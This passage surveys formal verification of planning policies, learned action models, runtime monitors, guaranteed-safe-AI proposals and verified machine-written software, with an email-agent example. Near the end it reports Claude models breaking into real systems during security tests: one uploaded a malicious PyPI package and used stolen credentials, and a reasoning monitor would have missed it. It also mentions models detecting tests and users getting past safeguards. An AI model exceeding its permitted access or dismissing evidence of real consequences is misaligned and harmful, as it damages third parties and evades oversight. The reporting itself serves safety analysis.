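A guarantee of reaching the goal with probability 1 doesn't depend on the exact probabilities, but a guarantee of reaching it within a time limit does. If the clumsy gripper succeeds with probability 0.9, as modeled, it has about a 1% chance of needing more than 20 cycles to clear ten blocks. If the true probability is 0.8, that chance rises to about 18%.

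Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compute an upper limit on the probability that a neural policy reaches an unsafe state within k steps. In their work the randomness comes from the policy, which chooses among actions with certain probabilities, while the model of the environment is deterministic. The method works as follows:

1. Group the states, which consist of real numbers such as position and speed, into regions.
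2. For each region, calculate the lowest and highest probability with which the network might choose each action, and where that action could lead. If the range of probabilities is too wide, split the region.
3. Calculate the chance of failure within k steps, assuming the worst case in every region.

Bacci and Parker prove that the result is never below the true failure probability in the model. It can be far above it, as the range of results for different ways of forming regions shows:

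| Task | Steps covered | Upper limits on failure |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a ball bouncing, narrow range of starts | 20 | 0 |
| Keeping a ball bouncing, wide range of starts | 20 | 0 to 0.63 |
| Following another car without hitting it | 7 | 0.031 to 0.62 |
| Balancing a pendulum | 6 | 0.057 |

For the wide range of starts, one way of grouping states into regions was enough to prove that the ball does not stop bouncing within 20 steps, while another gave an upper bound of 0.63 on the probability that it stops. A high bound may therefore reflect coarse regions rather than a dangerous policy.

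The numbers of steps are typically the largest that Bacci and Parker could check within three hours. A low limit on the chance of failure within seven steps doesn't guarantee safety over a long journey. For example, a system with a 1% chance of failure at each step is more likely than not to fail within 69 steps.

### Models learned from observation

The proofs so far use action models written by people. A program can also learn an action model from traces, which are records of executed action sequences. *Learning Lifted STRIPS Models from Action Traces Alone* (Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner, 2024) presents SIFT, an algorithm that does this without any state information, so it must learn the predicates too.

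SIFT assumes that the domain is well-formed, so every effect changes something. Suppose a trace shows an agent picking up a package, dropping it and picking it up again. SIFT tests whether some property of packages might change only when the agent picks one up. One pick-up would then have to make the property true and the other make it false, but the same action always has the same effect, so SIFT rejects this hypothesis. A property that changes with both picking up and dropping fits the trace, and it corresponds to "the agent is holding the package".

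Gösgens and colleagues prove that some finite set of traces is enough for SIFT to learn a model equivalent to the true one, provided that the traces also record when two of their states are the same. Equivalent models allow the same action sequences. But the theorem doesn't identify a sufficient set, and they note that proving a given set sufficient may be undecidable.

In experiments with five random traces per domain, the learned models passed every test in 12 of 14 domains. The exceptions were Grid, where none of the models passed, and Sokoban, where 4% did, even though these traces had 10,000 actions each. Most random traces in these domains get stuck in dead ends and miss much of what can happen. Models learned from random exploration can therefore be least reliable in domains where mistakes cannot be undone.

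SIFT also needs traces that name every object involved in an action, including ones an observer might not think to record. *Learning Lifted Action Models From Traces of Incomplete Actions and States* (2025) removes this requirement, but its algorithm, SYNTH, needs complete states. A newer algorithm, SYNTH+, needs only partial information about both actions and states. Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner (2026), in *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information About Actions*, prove that it can learn an equivalent model under certain conditions. One is that the agent can always return to the initial state, which isn't true in Spanner. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and SYNTH+ also learned some domains that don't meet them.

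Learning from images is harder. *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning* (Reiter and Gebler, 2026) trains a neural network on fully observed states without telling it which objects each action involved, and describes this as a step towards using images. *Learning Lifted Action Models from Unsupervised Visual Traces* (Xi, Gould and Thiébaux, 2026) trains neural networks to predict the states, the actions and the model from images, without being given the actions. At regular intervals, an optimization program replaces a few predicted traces with the closest logically consistent versions, and the networks train on these corrections.

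This method recovered the true preconditions and effects in all six experiments, which covered five domains. But people supplied the predicates, the names and arguments of the actions, and the first and last state of each trace. The result is also experimental, and Xi and colleagues could confirm it only because they already knew the true model.

A proof about a policy is only as good as the model it uses. The consequences depend on the kind of error, as these examples from Spanner show:

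| Error in the model | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| A missing effect | Tightening a nut doesn't use up the spanner. | A program that brings one spanner for all the nuts is provably complete, but fails in reality. |
| A missing precondition | The man can pick up a spanner from anywhere. | The plan contains an impossible action. |
| An unnecessary precondition | The man can walk only along one-way links. | Instances with two-way corridors seem unsolvable, but plans that the model allows still work. |

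Only the last kind of error leaves plans reliable, so a cautious learner can aim for it. In *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, Juba, Le and Stern (2021) start by treating every possible condition as a precondition of every action. They drop a condition when a trace shows the action succeeding without it, and add an effect when they see it happen. They prove that every plan that works in the resulting model also works in reality. A completeness proof therefore also holds in reality, but only for instances that are solvable in the more restrictive model.

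This method recovered the true model from at most two traces in 12 competition domains, but Juba and colleagues assume that actions are deterministic and that the learner observes every state completely and correctly.

### Errors in perception

Even with a perfect action model, a robot has to work out the current state from its sensors, and a single wrong atom can make a proven policy choose the wrong move. In one of the Blocksworld experiments by Xi and colleagues, the network classified 97.8% of individual atoms correctly. Each state had 36 atoms, so if the errors were independent, only about 45% of states would be entirely correct. That share would be higher if errors tended to occur together.

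One way to include perception in a proof is to model the images. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, verified a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft using a wing-mounted camera. The network takes a 128-pixel image as input, and nobody can write down a formula for all the images that look like a runway.

Katz and colleagues therefore trained a second network, a generator, to produce runway images. Its inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading and two numbers for other variation, such as which part of the dashed centre line is visible. Connecting the generator to the controller gives a single network with four inputs instead of 128. Existing tools can then calculate which steering commands are possible in each small range of positions and headings, and where those commands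 could take the aircraft. The analysis showed that the aircraft stays on the runway and gets close to the centre within a few seconds.

The guarantee covers only images the generator can produce. If its images vary too little, the proof is easier but less useful, as it is when validity constraints are too narrow. One of the generators that Katz and colleagues tried showed signs of this problem.

Coverage was measured by finding, for each training image, the closest image the generator could produce. This measure can't reveal conditions that are missing from the training data, which consisted of 10,000 simulated images of a 200-metre stretch of one runway. Snow, glare or a different airport could produce images that the proof doesn't cover.

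Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, find that learned robot policies are still often hard to interpret, poor at handling unfamiliar situations and vulnerable to deliberately misleading inputs. In their view, the complexity that made these policies capable also seems to limit how much people can trust them.

### Checking assumptions while a policy runs

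Some wrong assumptions become apparent during a run. A monitor, which is a program that watches the policy at work, can check several things:

- Before the first move, it can check that the instance satisfies the validity constraints.
- Before each action, it can check the preconditions and invariants.
- After each action, it can compare the new state with the model's prediction.
- Over many actions, it can compare how often accidents happen with the assumed rate.

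For example, suppose the clumsy gripper adds a block in 8 of its first 30 cycles. If the true rate were 10%, the chance of eight or more such accidents would be below 1%, so the assumed rate is probably too low. A monitor can also measure how far a system is from breaking a requirement by using signal temporal logic, one of the specification languages that Manganaris and colleagues describe. It could then raise the alarm before the requirement is broken.

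Monitoring has limits, though. A monitor that uses the same camera as the policy may accept the same false description of the state. An alarm can also come too late. If the man discovers that a spanner is broken only when he tries to use it, he is already at the gate and can't go back for another. To prevent this, he would have to test each spanner while others are still within reach, so someone would have to think of the problem beforehand.

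The system also needs a safe response to an alarm. A shield like the one by Zhu and colleagues hands control to a verified program, but the shield predicts the next state with the same model that may be wrong.

No monitor can detect a violation of fairness, because every finite run is fair by definition. After 1,000 failed attempts to lift a greasy block, the next attempt might still succeed. In practice, someone has to limit the number of attempts, and choosing a sensible limit requires an estimate of how likely each attempt is to succeed.

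## How far can such guarantees reach into open-ended tasks?

All the completeness proofs so far concern tasks that people had already described formally. Spanner, for example, has a fixed set of predicates, actions with known effects, and a set of atoms as its goal, none of which an open-ended task has.

Suppose a language model reads and answers a person's email and can make purchases with their card. The person writes, "Sort out a present for my sister's birthday, nothing too expensive."

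No fixed set of predicates is enough for this task, because the next message may mention a nut allergy, a customs form or a family quarrel, any of which could matter. Nobody has a complete model of the effects of the agent's actions either. An email changes what its recipient knows, but what they do next depends on much that the agent can't observe. The goal is stated in ordinary language, and reasonable people could disagree about whether a $60 scarf meets it.

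### What a proof about an email agent could cover

A proof that a policy solves every instance in a class starts with a formal description of the instances. Incoming email is easy to describe formally, since every message has a sender, recipients, a date and some text. The class can include every possible text so that it isn't too narrow, but it then includes messages written to trick the agent, and the theorem has to hold for those too.

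A proof also needs a description of the policy that breaks down into a manageable number of cases, which the model's billions of weights don't provide. For some properties, though, the proof can ignore the model. Suppose the agent can't pay for anything directly and has to send each request to a small payment program. Let L be the monthly limit and s the amount spent so far this month, starting at zero. The program approves a payment p only if

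s + p ≤ L,

and then adds p to s. If s is at most L before a request, it is still at most L afterwards, whether or not the program approves the payment. So s never exceeds L, whatever the model does.

This invariant is only useful if it describes the real payment system. If two requests arrive together and the program compares both with the old value of s, the total can exceed the limit. Handling one request at a time prevents this. A $10 trial can also turn into a subscription that the seller charges every month without a new request. Blocking those charges requires a card that rejects every charge the program hasn't approved.

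Progress is harder to define. The number of unanswered messages is a poor measure, because answers lead to new messages and an agent could bring the number to zero by replying "OK" to everything. A limit on the number of actions would make the agent stop, but possibly before it had finished. A trusted checker such as Lean's kernel could check a proof that the agent stays within the spending limit, but no comparable program can check whether a present is suitable.

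| What the person wants | A formal version | What the formal version misses |
|---|---|---|
| No overspending | Approved payments never exceed $200 a month. | Whether the purchases were worth the money |
| No leaks of medical records | No file from the medical folder goes to an address outside a list. | The agent can describe a file in its own words. |
| No lost messages | Every deleted message stays in an archive for 30 days. | The person may not know that a message is there. |
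| Polite replies | No reply contains a word from a list of insults. | Most ways of being rude |
| A suitable present | The item costs less than $60 and should arrive before the birthday. | Whether the sister will like it |

The first three formal versions are useful because they concern events that software controls, such as payments and deletions. The last two are poor substitutes for what the person wants, because politeness and suitability depend on what words mean and how people react.

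### World model, specification and verifier

Some researchers want to extend guarantees to much more general AI systems. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that such systems should have three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and how uncertain this description is.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
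- A verifier produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification in the world model.

In a planning proof, the action schemas are the world model, the requirement to reach the goal is the specification, and Lean is the verifier.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't provide enough assurance for powerful systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. A system might also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. The researchers compare AI with bridge building. About 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and engineers later used a better theory of structures to reduce the rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

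The paper grades each component by how much safety it would provide. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect is a weak world model, while a causal model that experts have fully audited is a much stronger one. Specifications range from human judges' impressions to a formal account of everything people might want. Only the top three of the eleven verifier levels provide strong guarantees. A verifier at the lowest of those three can at least calculate how much of the space of possibilities it hasn't covered.

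One objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a guarantee can take errors in the model into account. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a property proved for those steps holds in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If errors are independent, an email agent with an error rate of one in 1,000 actions has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 actions without an error. Raising this chance to 99% requires an error rate of about one in 100,000.

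They also suggest a way to model people without predicting what they will do. The world model can allow a person to respond in any of a set of ways, and the verifier then has to show that the specification holds for every response. The spending limit is an example, since it holds whatever anyone writes to the agent. But if the model allows the recipient of an email to do anything, no email is provably harmless. A proof that an email is harmless therefore has to assume that some responses won't happen, and someone has to justify that assumption.

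### What the programme had delivered by 2026

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed this approach with £59 million through a programme that Dalrymple first directed. The programme runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. The original plan was to demonstrate AI systems with guarantees in areas such as energy and supply chains, and so build support for a rule that powerful AI should act only through "gatekeepers", which would check its outputs against a formal specification.

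The plan has since changed twice. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the agency cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialized models because general models were improving faster than Dalrymple had expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved £18 million from this work to software tools for modelling and proof. It later dropped a second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the programme's main application. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

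The most concrete result in *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's overview of the programme, comes from a team led by the start-up HASH. The team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, then built a software library and mathematical models of the processes involved. ARIA's *Funded projects* also lists theoretical projects on probability, specification languages and proof certificates, some finished and some still active.

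Ammann's thesis describes tools under construction but no finished AI system with a quantitative guarantee, so the ambitious proposal remains largely untested. The programme's move towards cybersecurity is still informative because it shifted the work from physical systems to software, which is easier to model exactly.

### Objections and replies

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that strong guarantees about AI in the physical world are not realistic in the near term. One example is the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that its software was free of certain internal faults, but the proof didn't cover the atmosphere, the parachute or a defective transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk. Perfect software would therefore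 reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

Dickson's other main example is a machine that makes DNA to order. Proving that it never produces anything harmful would require predicting what a new virus does to a human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a living cell covered 20 minutes of an unusually simple cell's life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect simulation would need a detailed description of the body to start from, and in 2024 scientists had mapped only about a millionth of a human brain.

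A reader of Dickson's article objected that Dickson attacks a stronger claim than Dalrymple and colleagues make. One of their near-term examples is a DNA machine that provably can't make *certain* pathogens. Such a machine could compare each order with a list of known dangerous sequences, and proving that it rejects every match requires no model of the human body. But this proof wouldn't cover dangerous sequences missing from the list.

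Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote another of the proposals that Dickson criticizes, replied in the discussion of the article. He accepts that nobody can verify software in general, but argues that engineers can design particular systems to be provably safe. He also thinks physics is complete enough for everyday purposes, because its known laws cover everything people ordinarily experience. Another participant answered that engineers don't derive their models from those laws alone, and that someone who knew only quantum theory and had never seen ice could not work out in practice how water freezes under pressure.

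Another comment in the discussion concerns software. A proof can show that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but it is hard to see how anyone could specify that the program never triggers an unknown fault in a database server elsewhere on the internet. The interaction might look normal, and the specification would have to describe every other system that the program could affect. The email agent has the same problem, because an ordinary email might crash the recipient's mail software.

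Young goes further than Dickson in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, arguing that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental, not just practical. Part of the argument is that even simplified versions of the problem of having a system verify the meaning of its own outputs are NP-complete. Like the earlier results on verifying neural networks, this one doesn't rule out proofs for particular systems.

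The two sides disagree less about proofs than about which properties matter. Omohundro's approach is promising if the main danger is attackers breaking into computers, because engineers can often describe the relevant systems precisely. If the main danger is an AI system manipulating people or inventing a new pathogen, Dickson's objections are hard to answer. Dickson also expected AI to help more with finding proofs than with modelling and specification, and the evidence from software so far supports this.

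### Proofs of machine-written software

Of the tasks that lie between planning domains and the open world, software is the most favourable for such guarantees, because a program's instructions have exact meanings and a formula can often describe what the program should do. For example, a sorting program must return a list that is in order and contains the same items as the input. If the specification leaves out the second condition, a program that always returns an empty list is provably correct.

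Finding the proofs used to take the most work, but language models have changed this. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), Anthropic describes how dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

Similar methods now work on ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs concern the compiled code, which is what a computer runs. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running software on huge numbers of generated inputs (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123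 Open Source Libraries*, 2026). A library with proven security properties may still compute the wrong answer.

Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental cryptography library, has proofs of correctness too. Language models wrote the whole library in assembly, the low-level language of processors, with versions for six processor families. The Lean proofs show that each routine computes what its specification requires and that its running time doesn't reveal secret data. Nobody has to read the assembly code or the proofs, so the models can optimize the code aggressively.

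People do have to read the specifications, which language models also wrote. These describe both the cryptographic methods and each processor's instructions. The description of a processor is a small world model, and an error in how it describes an instruction can make a proven routine fail on the real chip. A processor is far easier to describe than a person's relatives, though, because it has a manual and a limited set of instructions.

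### Errors in specifications

*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) gives evidence on how often people get specifications wrong. It examines CLEVER, a collection of 161 short programming problems for testing verified code generation in Lean. For each problem, an AI agent must turn a description in words into a formal specification and prove it equivalent to one written by a person. The agent must then write a program and prove that it meets the human specification.

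CLEVER reported that the best methods completed all these steps for only one problem, but the agents that Sosso and colleagues tested did so for up to 59. Many of the other problems were impossible or misleading, because 80 of the 161 human specifications contained errors. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted all of these findings. On problems with sound starting points, the best agent succeeded 96.2% of the time.

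Another 13 failures occurred because the description allowed more than one reasonable reading and the agent's reading differed from the human one. Sosso and colleagues then asked Claude to write down every admissible reading of the problems it hadn't yet matched. The human specification was sound for 24 of these, but Claude's list included an equivalent version for only 9 of them. These descriptions were only a few lines about a simple function, and an instruction such as "nothing too expensive" leaves much more room for interpretation.

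Errors can also come from the formal language itself. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found many statements that overlook how Lean handles arithmetic. Lean's natural numbers have no negative values, so 2 − 3 equals 0. Suppose someone specifies the email agent's spending limit as "the remaining budget, L − s, is never below zero". With natural numbers, this is true even if the limit is $200 and the agent has spent $10,000, and it has a valid one-line proof.

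A suspiciously easy proof can reveal such a mistake. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recount that an AI system, Aristotle, solved one of the mathematician Paul Erdős's listed problems by proving a weaker version than he had intended. Nobody had noticed the mistake in the formal statement until Aristotle found a trivial proof. Unprovable statements can also reveal mistakes. In the CLEVER study, agents often responded to a faulty specification by explaining the fault or giving a counterexample.

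AI can therefore help find errors in specifications as well as proofs, but people still have to decide what they meant the specifications to say. Ammann expects that as proofs become more common, trust will depend more on specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully.

### A false assumption about the surroundings

Even when a specification is correct, the assumptions about the environment can be wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Each prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials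 from one of them to enter a security company's database.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to their surroundings as a simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had discounted strong evidence that the systems were real. Researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the original record and made this evidence clearer, but the model's behaviour changed little until the evidence was unambiguous.

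Suppose someone had proved before the tests that no action could affect an outside system, assuming the network was closed. Even a flawless proof would have protected nobody, because the network was open. Someone had to check the connection itself, without relying on the model's view of its situation. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. A simple program that tried to reach an outside address before each test could have detected the open connection.

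### Partial guarantees

An agent in an open-ended task can still work inside a system with some proven properties. One way to build such a system is to verify the components around the agent. One such component is seL4, a microkernel, which is the central part of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. In August 2026, Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on verifying seL4, completed a proof that on AArch64, a common type of processor, seL4 prevents applications from learning information without authorization. The proof depends on a published list of assumptions.

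On such a system, a separate application could store the person's passwords where the email agent couldn't read them. But the kernel can't control what the agent does with information it is allowed to have, such as the inbox.

Another option is to restrict the agent's actions, as the payment program does. The restrictions can depend on the situation. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a self-driving car that follows a full set of rules in the conditions its designers modelled. If a monitor detects other conditions, a backup system takes over and maintains a smaller set of safety rules. An email agent could similarly lose its permission to pay if messages arrive in a form its designers didn't expect. However, every restriction also limits how much the agent can help. An agent that can buy only from approved shops is safer, but it may not be able to buy the present the sister wants.

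We can also check the agent's outputs. Omohundro suggests that an untrusted AI system should deliver a design or action with a proof that it meets a stated goal. A trusted program then checks the proof, as Lean does for machine-written planning programs. Dalrymple and colleagues note that such a checker can be just a few hundred lines of code.

Some parts of an open-ended task can be formal enough for such guarantees. If someone asks an agent to arrange a weekend away, a program can check that the train arrives before the ferry leaves, that the hotel booking covers every night, and that the total is within the budget. The agent might also use a proven general policy to plan the connections. These checks assume the timetable is correct, and they don't show that the person will enjoy the hotel.

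The spending limit caps the person's losses from bad purchases at $200 a month, but there is no such cap on the harm that one badly judged email to an employer could do. The agent could save emails to the employer as drafts, and a verified program could ensure that none is sent without the person's approval, though not that the person reads the draft carefully first.
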